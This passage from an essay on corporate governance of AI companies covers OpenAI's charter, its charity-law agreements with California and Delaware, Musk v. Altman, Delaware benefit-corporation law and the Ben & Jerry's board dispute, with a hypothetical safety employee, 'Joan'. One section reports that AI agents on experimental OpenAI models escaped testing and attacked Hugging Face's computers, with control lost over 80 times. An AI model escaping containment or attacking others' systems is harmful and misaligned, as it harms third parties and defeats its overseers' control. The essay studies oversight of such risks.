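*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits "superstakeholders". On this view, OpenAI had limited the power of ordinary investors but given equity to people it could not do without, who then had both a reason and the means to protect its commercial value. The charter had promised to minimise such conflicts of interest.

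At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Brockman revealed that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's value had risen to $852 billion by then, and at the price planned in 2023 the same stake would have been worth about $3 billion. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, testified about their decision. The jury did not have to consider whether they were right, because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

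The board had given ordinary employees very little explanation, and many of them admired Altman, so Brockman's wealth doesn't prove that they were protecting their own. They also accused the directors of undermining the mission, whose wording, "benefits all of humanity", was vague enough for both sides to cite. The directors had the better claim to interpret the mission because the law made them responsible for it, but this did not persuade the employees, whose work they needed.

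### The Superalignment promise

OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this effort. The promise did not cover computing power that OpenAI obtained later, and OpenAI did not say how much of the total the team would receive each year.

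Leike and Sutskever both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn later reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received its 20 percent. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors.

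Altman replied that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. He and Brockman then defended the company's safety record in a longer statement. Neither reply included a figure for the computing power the team had received.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI still had more than three years to deliver the rest when the team closed. But Leike, who had led the team, publicly supported the central complaint. A promise of 20 percent should have been much easier to check than a duty to humanity, but only OpenAI had the records, and nobody outside could make it publish them. Leike could ask for the computers, complain to his managers or resign.

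### Scarcity, unity and cost

One explanation for these results is that staff can use a company's published principles to persuade its managers only while staff are scarce and united, and complying means giving up little. Each of these conditions fits only some of the cases.

Google employees had more leverage in 2018 because the company was competing hard for engineers. Employees told Nolan that layoffs and the prospect of automation have since weakened their position. People who are worried about losing their jobs have less reason to threaten to quit. In July 2026, Google employees delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for protection from layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026).

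DeepMind's researchers are still hard to replace, however. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years and worries about people leaving. When Liguori resigned, she revealed that her contract barred her from criticising DeepMind for life, and the company is now seeking to change such clauses. It has not restored the weapons pledge. The researchers' scarcity seems to have helped more with a contract term that was easy to change than with the company's dealings with a major customer.

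Protests by about 5 percent of Google's staff were enough to end Google's work on Maven, while a similar share of DeepMind achieved almost nothing in 2024. The 2026 letter eventually attracted about 1,000 signatures, well under 1 percent of Alphabet's workforce. This may be partly because Google had made organising harder. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some staff didn't know the letter existed.

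OpenAI's employees were far more united than Google's ever were, but they united against the directors who were trying to enforce the mission. Employees' unity helps enforce a company's published principles only if they support those principles. Safety staff should therefore be careful about relying on their colleagues' bargaining power, since colleagues who own equity may use it against them.

The evidence best fits the explanation that Google refuses military work when it has little to lose. It gave up Maven, a small contract, but signed the classified deal while the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing similar terms. Google also withdrew its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, but it had several competitors and wasn't certain to win. By 2026, refusing had become riskier, and Google could point out that OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had already agreed.

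A DeepMind researcher described employees' leverage in much the same way to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The researcher said it had never been very direct and consisted of making controversial projects too much trouble to continue. A dam manager makes a similar calculation when deciding whether to change a project to avoid a lawsuit, but the fishing association can sue him even if jobs are scarce and every biologist at the agency keeps quiet. Google's employees have to make the trouble themselves, and do so again for each new contract.

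Some of them are now seeking a legal right to negotiate. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition by 98 percent. They want Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Google did not voluntarily recognise the union. In November, that union and another applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, for a ballot covering roughly 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

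The law would require Google to respect the result of a ballot on union recognition, but the unions might still be unable to make it discuss the weapons pledge. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's lawyers say employees may negotiate over matters like holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts the company accepts. British law has traditionally limited compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more.

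## Charity law and OpenAI's nonprofit mission

OpenAI's employees have one advantage over Google's because a nonprofit controls their company, and American law ties a nonprofit's assets to its stated purpose. If the directors ignore that purpose, a state attorney general can take them to court. The attorneys general of Delaware and California relied on this power when they changed the terms of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Both investigated the company in 2026, after its AI agents attacked another company's computers.

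### Why a charitable purpose is harder to ignore

If donors give $10 million to a charity whose founding document says it will run a children's hospital, the directors can't spend the money on a hotel, however profitable, or share it among themselves. If they try, the attorney general can ask a court to stop them, make them return the money or remove them. A company that had only announced on its website that it cared about children's health would be free to build the hotel.

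OpenAI's nonprofit is in the same position as the hospital charity. Its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware. The state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit also holds charitable assets in California. In his agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General cites a statute that gives his office primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, even if the nonprofit is incorporated elsewhere.

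Courts have generally left suits over a charity's mission to the state attorney general, partly so that charities don't spend their money fighting everyone who disagrees with them. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so if every beneficiary could sue over it, anyone in the world could. Directors can usually sue their fellow directors too, and some courts allow donors to sue if they attached conditions to their gifts. A safety employee may know more about a dangerous model than anyone in the attorney general's office, but the job gives her no right to sue over the charity's purpose.

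A safety employee can write to the attorney general, who does not have to act. Under NEPA, by contrast, a fishing association can sue over a dam even if every public official wants it built. Enforcement of charity law therefore depends on whether one or two elected officials, who have many other cases to pursue, take an interest.

OpenAI's purpose is also much vaguer than a hospital's. An attorney general therefore has a much better chance of stopping a transfer of the charity's assets or control than of proving that the directors misjudged a model's risks.

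### The first plan and the former employees' brief

In October 2024, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. Under the plan OpenAI announced that December, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more control over the business than any other minority shareholder.

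The split would have greatly reduced the states' authority. Charity law gave them power over OpenAI's business only because a charity controlled that business. After the split, they could still have checked that the nonprofit spent its money properly on health care, but they could not have used its mission to restrain the company building AGI.

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing over its turn towards profit. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court to let them file an amicus brief, in which outsiders offer information or arguments (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, 2025). Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the request for them. According to The Decoder, they had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, some as research or policy leads, and considered nonprofit control a critical condition for joining.

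Former OpenAI employees argued in Musk's lawsuit that if the nonprofit agreed to give up control, it "would fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025). They also said that giving up control would contradict OpenAI's published charter and betray the employees and donors who had relied on the company's commitments (MLex, *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit*, 2025). The former employees could not enforce the charter themselves, but if OpenAI had used it to attract staff and money, it was at least evidence of what the company had told people its mission required.

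The judge refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions involved in deciding whether to dismiss Musk's claims. She did not say whether the former employees were right about the charter.

The former employees' argument also reached the attorneys general. Less than two weeks after the court filing, former employees and outside experts, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter against the plan, as Fortune reported. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Delaware credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for the change. The attorneys general had a strong bargaining position because SoftBank had made half of a $40 billion investment depend on the restructuring, and OpenAI could not safely complete it while they objected.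 It is much harder to know how far the former employees influenced them.

In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was fully meeting its legal obligations and that many of its critics' legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

The attorneys general also treated safety as part of the nonprofit's legal purpose. According to MLex (2025), they told OpenAI's board in September, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, that its charitable mission required it to ensure AI was deployed safely and that they would enforce this requirement. A safety employee making the same point to a manager could now cite two officials with the power to sue.

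### The October 2025 agreements

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the two documents and compared the result with both the old structure and the first plan:

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
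| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints the PBC's directors and can veto safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | In every decision | No | In safety and security decisions |
| States' oversight through charity law | Whole business | Almost none over the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
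| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly 9–19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit's power comes from a special class of shares, and the agreement with California lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to ever give them up.

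Under both documents, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain criticized this rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as those about lobbying.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. This could matter a great deal to Joan. If she relied only on OpenAI's safety framework, her manager could reply that the model had passed. The committee could still stop the release if her evidence worried its members. But the fuller description of the committee's powers is in a September 2024 board document that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal.

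The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive all the information its directors receive about safety and security. The nonprofit can also call on the PBC's research, models and employees without paying for them, if it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

California's attorney general also gained regular access to OpenAI. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people at the PBC must be available every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, the loss of its right to appoint directors or a move out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. He has no automatic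 veto, so he would have to ask a court to intervene if OpenAI went ahead despite his objection.

Both states also secured a commitment that the PBC will use the published charter's principles to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain quotes one of Delaware's lawyers calling the charter a key concession. If Joan's manager told her that the company now worked from Altman's five newer principles, she could point to this commitment, although it doesn't make each of the charter's promises binding.

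Many of the terms resemble NEPA's action-forcing provisions. The states can easily check, for example, whether OpenAI gave 21 days' notice or put the committee's chair on the wrong board. The terms are fairly hard to undo, since neither OpenAI nor California can end their agreement without the other's written consent, but a future attorney general could give that consent or neglect to enforce the terms.

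### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in August 2024, might have tested the mission in court. He had donated $38 million to OpenAI. At the trial in spring 2026, his lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had used a charity to build a business worth $800 billion. One of them compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk's donations came with no conditions, according to The Decoder (2026).

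The jury heard claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense). Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach through its 2023 investment. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

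The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so OpenAI would win if that period had started before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to decide the question before trial because the facts were disputed.

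On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion, but she adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors had stopped at the first question on their form, so neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

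The Daily Journal reported that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "a substantive one", while Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed that it contained no finding on the breach. Molo is right that the jury decided little. The verdict concerned one donor's delay, which does not by itself determine whether an attorney general could bring a similar claim.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Winning will be difficult because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one, according to Fortune (2026). Even if Musk won, the court might only order a new trial, which would leave the question about the mission unanswered.

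The trial brought out information that OpenAI's critics could use. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that in May 2026 the campaign coalition EyesOnOpenAI cited the case when it asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI had signed the $20 billion contract about two months after its agreement with California. Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year. Although the coalition couldn't sue over the mission, it could give the attorney general a more specific reason to investigate OpenAI.

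### The agreement's first year

The agreement with California gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was already the first. OpenAI met the requirement on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card* therefore concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control but not its intent. The same people have to supervise the company in one role and run it in the other. The agreement requires them to attend annual training on their duties, but Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the roles separate. If most of them were loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors would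 matter very little.

The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour growth. Its right to extra shares depends on the PBC's share value rising at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this might bias the safety committee towards speed when caution would be better for the public. The directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions, but the nonprofit is itself a large shareholder, and it could persuade itself that more money would help the mission.

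*OpenAI Report Card* is less reliable on safety. It says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but its list starts with the Superalignment team, which OpenAI closed 17 months before the agreement with California. It also says the agreement requires the nonprofit to staff the safety committee properly. The agreement allows the nonprofit to obtain staff from the company but doesn't require the committee to have any. Not For Private Gain had recommended full-time staff and outside experts because a few part-time directors can't realistically oversee thousands of employees by themselves.

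### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it only realised it had lost control of the agents when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

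The safety committee's best-known power, over model releases, was of little use here because OpenAI wasn't releasing these models. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, so it could in principle have demanded a more secure testing environment, but only if it had known that the existing one was weak. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. If any employees noticed those signs, the agreement did not require anyone to pass their concerns to the committee.

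Both states that had approved the restructuring began to investigate. California served a subpoena around the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Delaware had served one by early November, as Baker reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). An investigative subpoena demands information and doesn't mean the state has found a violation.

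California sued the nonprofit and the PBC on 16 November under two general laws. One prohibits unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is roughly something that endangers or interferes with the community at large. The state wants civil penalties and a court order to end the danger.

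California's deception claim concerns OpenAI's public statements that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI didn't follow its internal safety policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. A company is normally free to break a voluntary policy, but it may be liable if it tells customers that it is following the policy when it isn't. The state can therefore indirectly enforce promises that nobody could enforce directly. OpenAI could reduce its risk of liability either by improving its safeguards or by promising less.

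California cites no charity statute as the basis of its case, and doesn't mention the 2025 agreement when it introduces its allegations. A charity law claim would probably have required the state to show that the nonprofit's directors had failed in their duties, which may be harder than proving that the company endangered and misled people. California could have brought much the same case against a company with no charitable mission, so a victory would provide little evidence of how well the mission binds OpenAI.

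The dispute over information reflects worse on the agreement. Its regular meetings with OpenAI were supposed to give California "timely information about its operations", but the state complains that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but California says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, meetings with executives were a poor way to learn what the staff who ran the tests knew.

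*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards. Other laboratories may well struggle to control their agents too, but that doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The court has not yet tested California's evidence.

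### What safety staff can do with the agreement

The agreement with California gives safety staff no formal role. It doesn't entitle them to speak to the safety committee or see what their managers tell it, and it doesn't protect them if they complain. It requires only directors and senior members of the company to be available to meet the attorney general's office.

Joan still has better arguments than she would at Google. Suppose she thinks OpenAI's testing environment is too weak to contain a new model, and her manager says fixing it would delay a product by two months. She can reply that directors are not allowed to weigh the delay's cost against safety, and that the nonprofit's committee can require the fix. Her manager might take her more seriously for fear that Kolter or the attorney general would later ask why he had ignored her.

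If Joan's manager still refuses, her success depends on whether the committee hears about the problem. Kolter must receive the safety information that the PBC's directors receive, but that won't help if the manager leaves Joan's findings out of the report to the board. The committee could bypass him by using the nonprofit's right to call on the company's employees and asking Joan to brief it directly, but it would first have to know that she had something to report.

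Joan's last resort is the attorney general. So far the two states have mostly reacted to events that were already public, such as OpenAI's plan to restructure, the deaths of young ChatGPT users and the attack on Hugging Face. She would be asking them to act on a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, and would need to give them enough technical evidence to justify an investigation.

Staff can also help an attorney general build a case by speaking publicly. In its complaint, California quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The employees had no right to bring the suit themselves, but the state used their words to argue that better oversight of OpenAI's models was urgent.

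## Public benefit corporation law and the Ben & Jerry's board

California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it, but most companies with a public mission have no controlling charity. Many are public benefit corporations (PBCs), like OpenAI's for-profit arm and its rival Anthropic, and depend on a short chapter of Delaware company law. That chapter lets directors put a mission ahead of profit, but gives almost nobody a way to make them do so. Some founders have therefore made people whom investors can't easily dismiss responsible for the mission. The longest test of this idea was at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where an independent board worked alongside a multinational owner for two decades before the two went to court.

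### What the statute requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The benefit can be almost any good effect, or reduction in harm, for someone other than shareholders.

Section 365 requires directors to balance this benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company affects, but it doesn't say how much weight each should get. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) point out that directors could give profit a third of the weight, or only 20 percent. By the same logic, they could give it 90 percent.

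The same section protects directors whose decision is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Suppose Joan reports that her company's new model gives too much help to people who want to break into computer networks. The directors read her report, discuss it for an hour and release the model anyway, because a two-month delay would cost $500 million. If none of them has a conflict of interest, they have almost certainly met their duty, and they would also have met it by accepting the delay.

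At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include objectives, standards for measuring progress, facts and an assessment of the company's success. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, so an AI company could measure safety by how many employees had completed a training course. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it. OpenAI promised the two states yearly public reports, but the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* notes that the agreements specify no metrics or outside benchmark for those reports.

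### Who can sue

Only shareholders can sue over the balance, because under the statute directors owe no such duty to the other people a PBC affects. Section 367 requires the shareholders who sue to own together at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, either 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Suppose Joan owns $4 million of stock in a company worth $1 trillion, and all its shares have the same value. While the company is unlisted, she needs allies who bring the total to $20 billion. Once it lists, she can sue alone:

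| | Unlisted | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum holding | $20 billion | $2 million |
| Employees needed, with $4 million each | 5,000 | 1 |
| Employees needed, with $500,000 each | 40,000 | 4 |

A stock market listing would therefore make the minimum 10,000 times smaller. This may soon matter at Anthropic, which filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). But Joan would be suing as an investor, and finding the danger would give her no additional rights. She would also have to sue her employer's directors and overcome the protection in section 365.

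### The record in court

No court appears to have held directors liable for neglecting a public benefit. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* describes case law on PBC directors' duties as scarce. Very few people can bring such a case, so the lack of rulings doesn't show that directors have looked after their companies' missions.

The most important ruling so far came in a case brought by shareholders who wanted the company to give more weight to their financial interests. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, urgently needed cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would let them convert their existing loans into stock at a very low price, raising their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Shareholders who together owned more than half the stock asked for a vote, but a committee of independent directors approved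 the deal without one.

When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, held that this duty doesn't bind PBC directors, because they have to balance price against other interests. He left open whether courts should still ask if the balance was reasonable. The shareholders lost under either approach, because they admitted that the committee was disinterested and, in their complaint, criticised only its search for a better price.

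Cook also explained what "informed" might mean. If courts apply the stricter test, shareholders must allege facts suggesting that directors failed to take reasonable steps to learn about all three interests. This could help someone in Joan's position. If she had warned in writing that a model was dangerous and her manager had kept the warning from the board, a shareholder with a large enough stake could argue that the directors had not informed themselves about the people the model might harm. Directors who had read her warning and rejected it would be less exposed to that claim than directors who had never asked about the danger. Under the more lenient test, however, the shareholder would have to show something close to recklessness.

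Even a successful suit would probably not cost the directors any money. The statute lets a PBC's certificate protect them from paying damages for failing to balance the required interests, as long as they have no conflict of interest. Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI's certificate includes such a protection, which leaves shareholders less reason to sue.

### Permission to choose the mission

Defenders of the PBC form argue that it was meant to protect directors who want to do the right thing. Directors' duties are different at an ordinary company such as Meta, Facebook's parent. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm its business did to the wider economy, because most investors also own stock in many other companies. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed his case. In a passage that Cook quotes, the court said that directors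 of an ordinary company must seek to maximise that company's long-term value for its shareholders.

Suppose an AI company could earn $3 billion by selling a surveillance tool that its directors think would do serious harm. To refuse the contract, directors of an ordinary company must believe that refusing will eventually benefit shareholders, perhaps by protecting the company's reputation. Courts seldom question such explanations closely, and Fried and Reiter accept that ordinary managers can get away with sacrificing profit if they do so modestly, subtly or occasionally. Directors of a public benefit corporation can sacrifice profit openly and repeatedly, and can give the harm itself as their reason.

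The difference is greatest when someone wants to buy the company. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Cook cites, has explained that an ordinary corporation's board can't then prefer the bidder who would treat employees, customers or society best. A PBC's board could sell to a lower bidder that promised to continue the company's safety research.

The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote after the MPower ruling that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. Critics doubt that directors must do so. The Grunin Center contrasts Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 with the deal OpenAI signed, which OpenAI could plausibly describe as cooperation with government for the public good. The center concludes that the PBC form did not constrain the companies in this case.

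Both sides are describing the same discretion that the PBC statute gives directors. Joan can cite the statute if her manager says that the company's only duty is to its shareholders, but it doesn't help her if he says that the directors considered her evidence and decided to go ahead. Shareholders normally elect those directors, so they may soon replace a board that repeatedly puts the mission first.

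### Dropping the status

A company can also stop being a PBC. Section 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still required the approval of two-thirds of the shares to do this, but Delaware removed that rule in 2020. A PBC can now leave the form by amending its certificate in the ordinary way, which normally requires the board's approval and a majority of the voting shares. At MPower, the two lenders would have more than enough votes once they converted their loans, and the deal also lets them appoint seven directors.

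Elon Musk set up his AI company, xAI, in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. In August 2025, CNBC reported that state records showed xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The public had not noticed for more than a year. Nevada's law differs from Delaware's, so we can learn little from the case about how Delaware's rules work, but it shows that a founder who controls a company can quietly remove its public purpose.

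A company can make it harder to give up public benefit corporation (PBC) status by giving someone other than its investors a veto. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation gives one to its nonprofit. The founders of Ben & Jerry's negotiated something similar long before Delaware created the PBC in 2013.

### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for progressive causes as well as ice cream. By 1999 its stock had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with an independent board.

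Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, one of them with the chief executive it appointed. Nine independent directors held the others and chose their own successors, and only they could request the removal of one of their own. The merger terms gave the board "primary responsibility" for the company's historical social mission and for the integrity of its brand. The board could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity. It also directed the company's charitable giving. Unilever kept control of finance, operations and everything else.

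According to Fried and Reiter, the two sides settled their disagreements in private for about 20 years. For example, the board says in its own lawsuit that Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the board objected. If that is right, the directors could influence a major business decision without going to court.

### Sales in the Israeli settlements

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, including in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that sales in the occupied territories were inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law barred him from selling in Israel while refusing to supply the settlements.

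Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added to the announcement a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had to send their own statement to NBC because the people who ran the company's website reported to the chief executive. A board that oversees safety at an AI company could have the same problem if all the researchers work for the managers the board is meant to restrain.

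Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled with him by transferring the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements under Hebrew and Arabic trademarks. The independent directors sued the following month.

The merger agreement stated that breaches would cause irreparable harm and that Ben & Jerry's could obtain a court order to prevent them, but the directors still had to convince a judge that damage to the social mission was real and imminent. In August, Judge Andrew Carter refused to block the transfer. He found the alleged harm to the mission "too speculative", partly because the products would carry no English trademarks, according to CBS News' *Judge rejects Ben & Jerry's bid to block ice cream sales*. Unilever said that the deal had closed before the directors sued, Food Dive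 reported.

The board settled with Unilever in December 2022, leaving the transfer to Zinger in place. Unilever agreed to make two payments of $2.5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It also agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and in 2023 promised $2 million a year for at least ten years.

### The later suits and the new directors

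The settlement soon led to another dispute. Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its first rejection reasonable. That November the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had withheld money and blocked Ben & Jerry's from speaking about Gaza. They later accused it of suppressing criticism of President Trump and of removing a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said the chief executive had resigned. In June 2025, after a disagreement over an audit, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had been receiving about $5 million a year.

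In December 2025, Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum. New bylaws then limited independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which forced out Mittal and two others. Directors also had to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026, six of the eight board members had left, and the other two had links to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would choose other directors.

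The former directors call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules (BakeryAndSnacks, *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase*, 2026). Mittal has separately sued Unilever for defamation. The foundation joined the directors' case to enforce what it considers the owners' contractual obligations (McQuiston, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, 2026).

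On 21 August 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He wrote that the board's powers were listed exhaustively and "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The foundation had no such right either. Castel acknowledged a tension between the board's authority over the mission and the limits on its power to sue. The directors can still pursue the missed payments on their own behalf and challenge the new eligibility rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

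The merger terms had made the directors responsible for the mission without clearly letting them enforce it in the company's name. Ben & Jerry's had only one shareholder, its parent, so no other shareholder could step in. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that this leaves any wholly owned mission company vulnerable to its parent, and that the parent should owe the company duties similar to a fiduciary's. The PBC form would not solve this by itself, because only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and the parent would have to sue its own subsidiary's directors.

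### Mission guardians at AI companies

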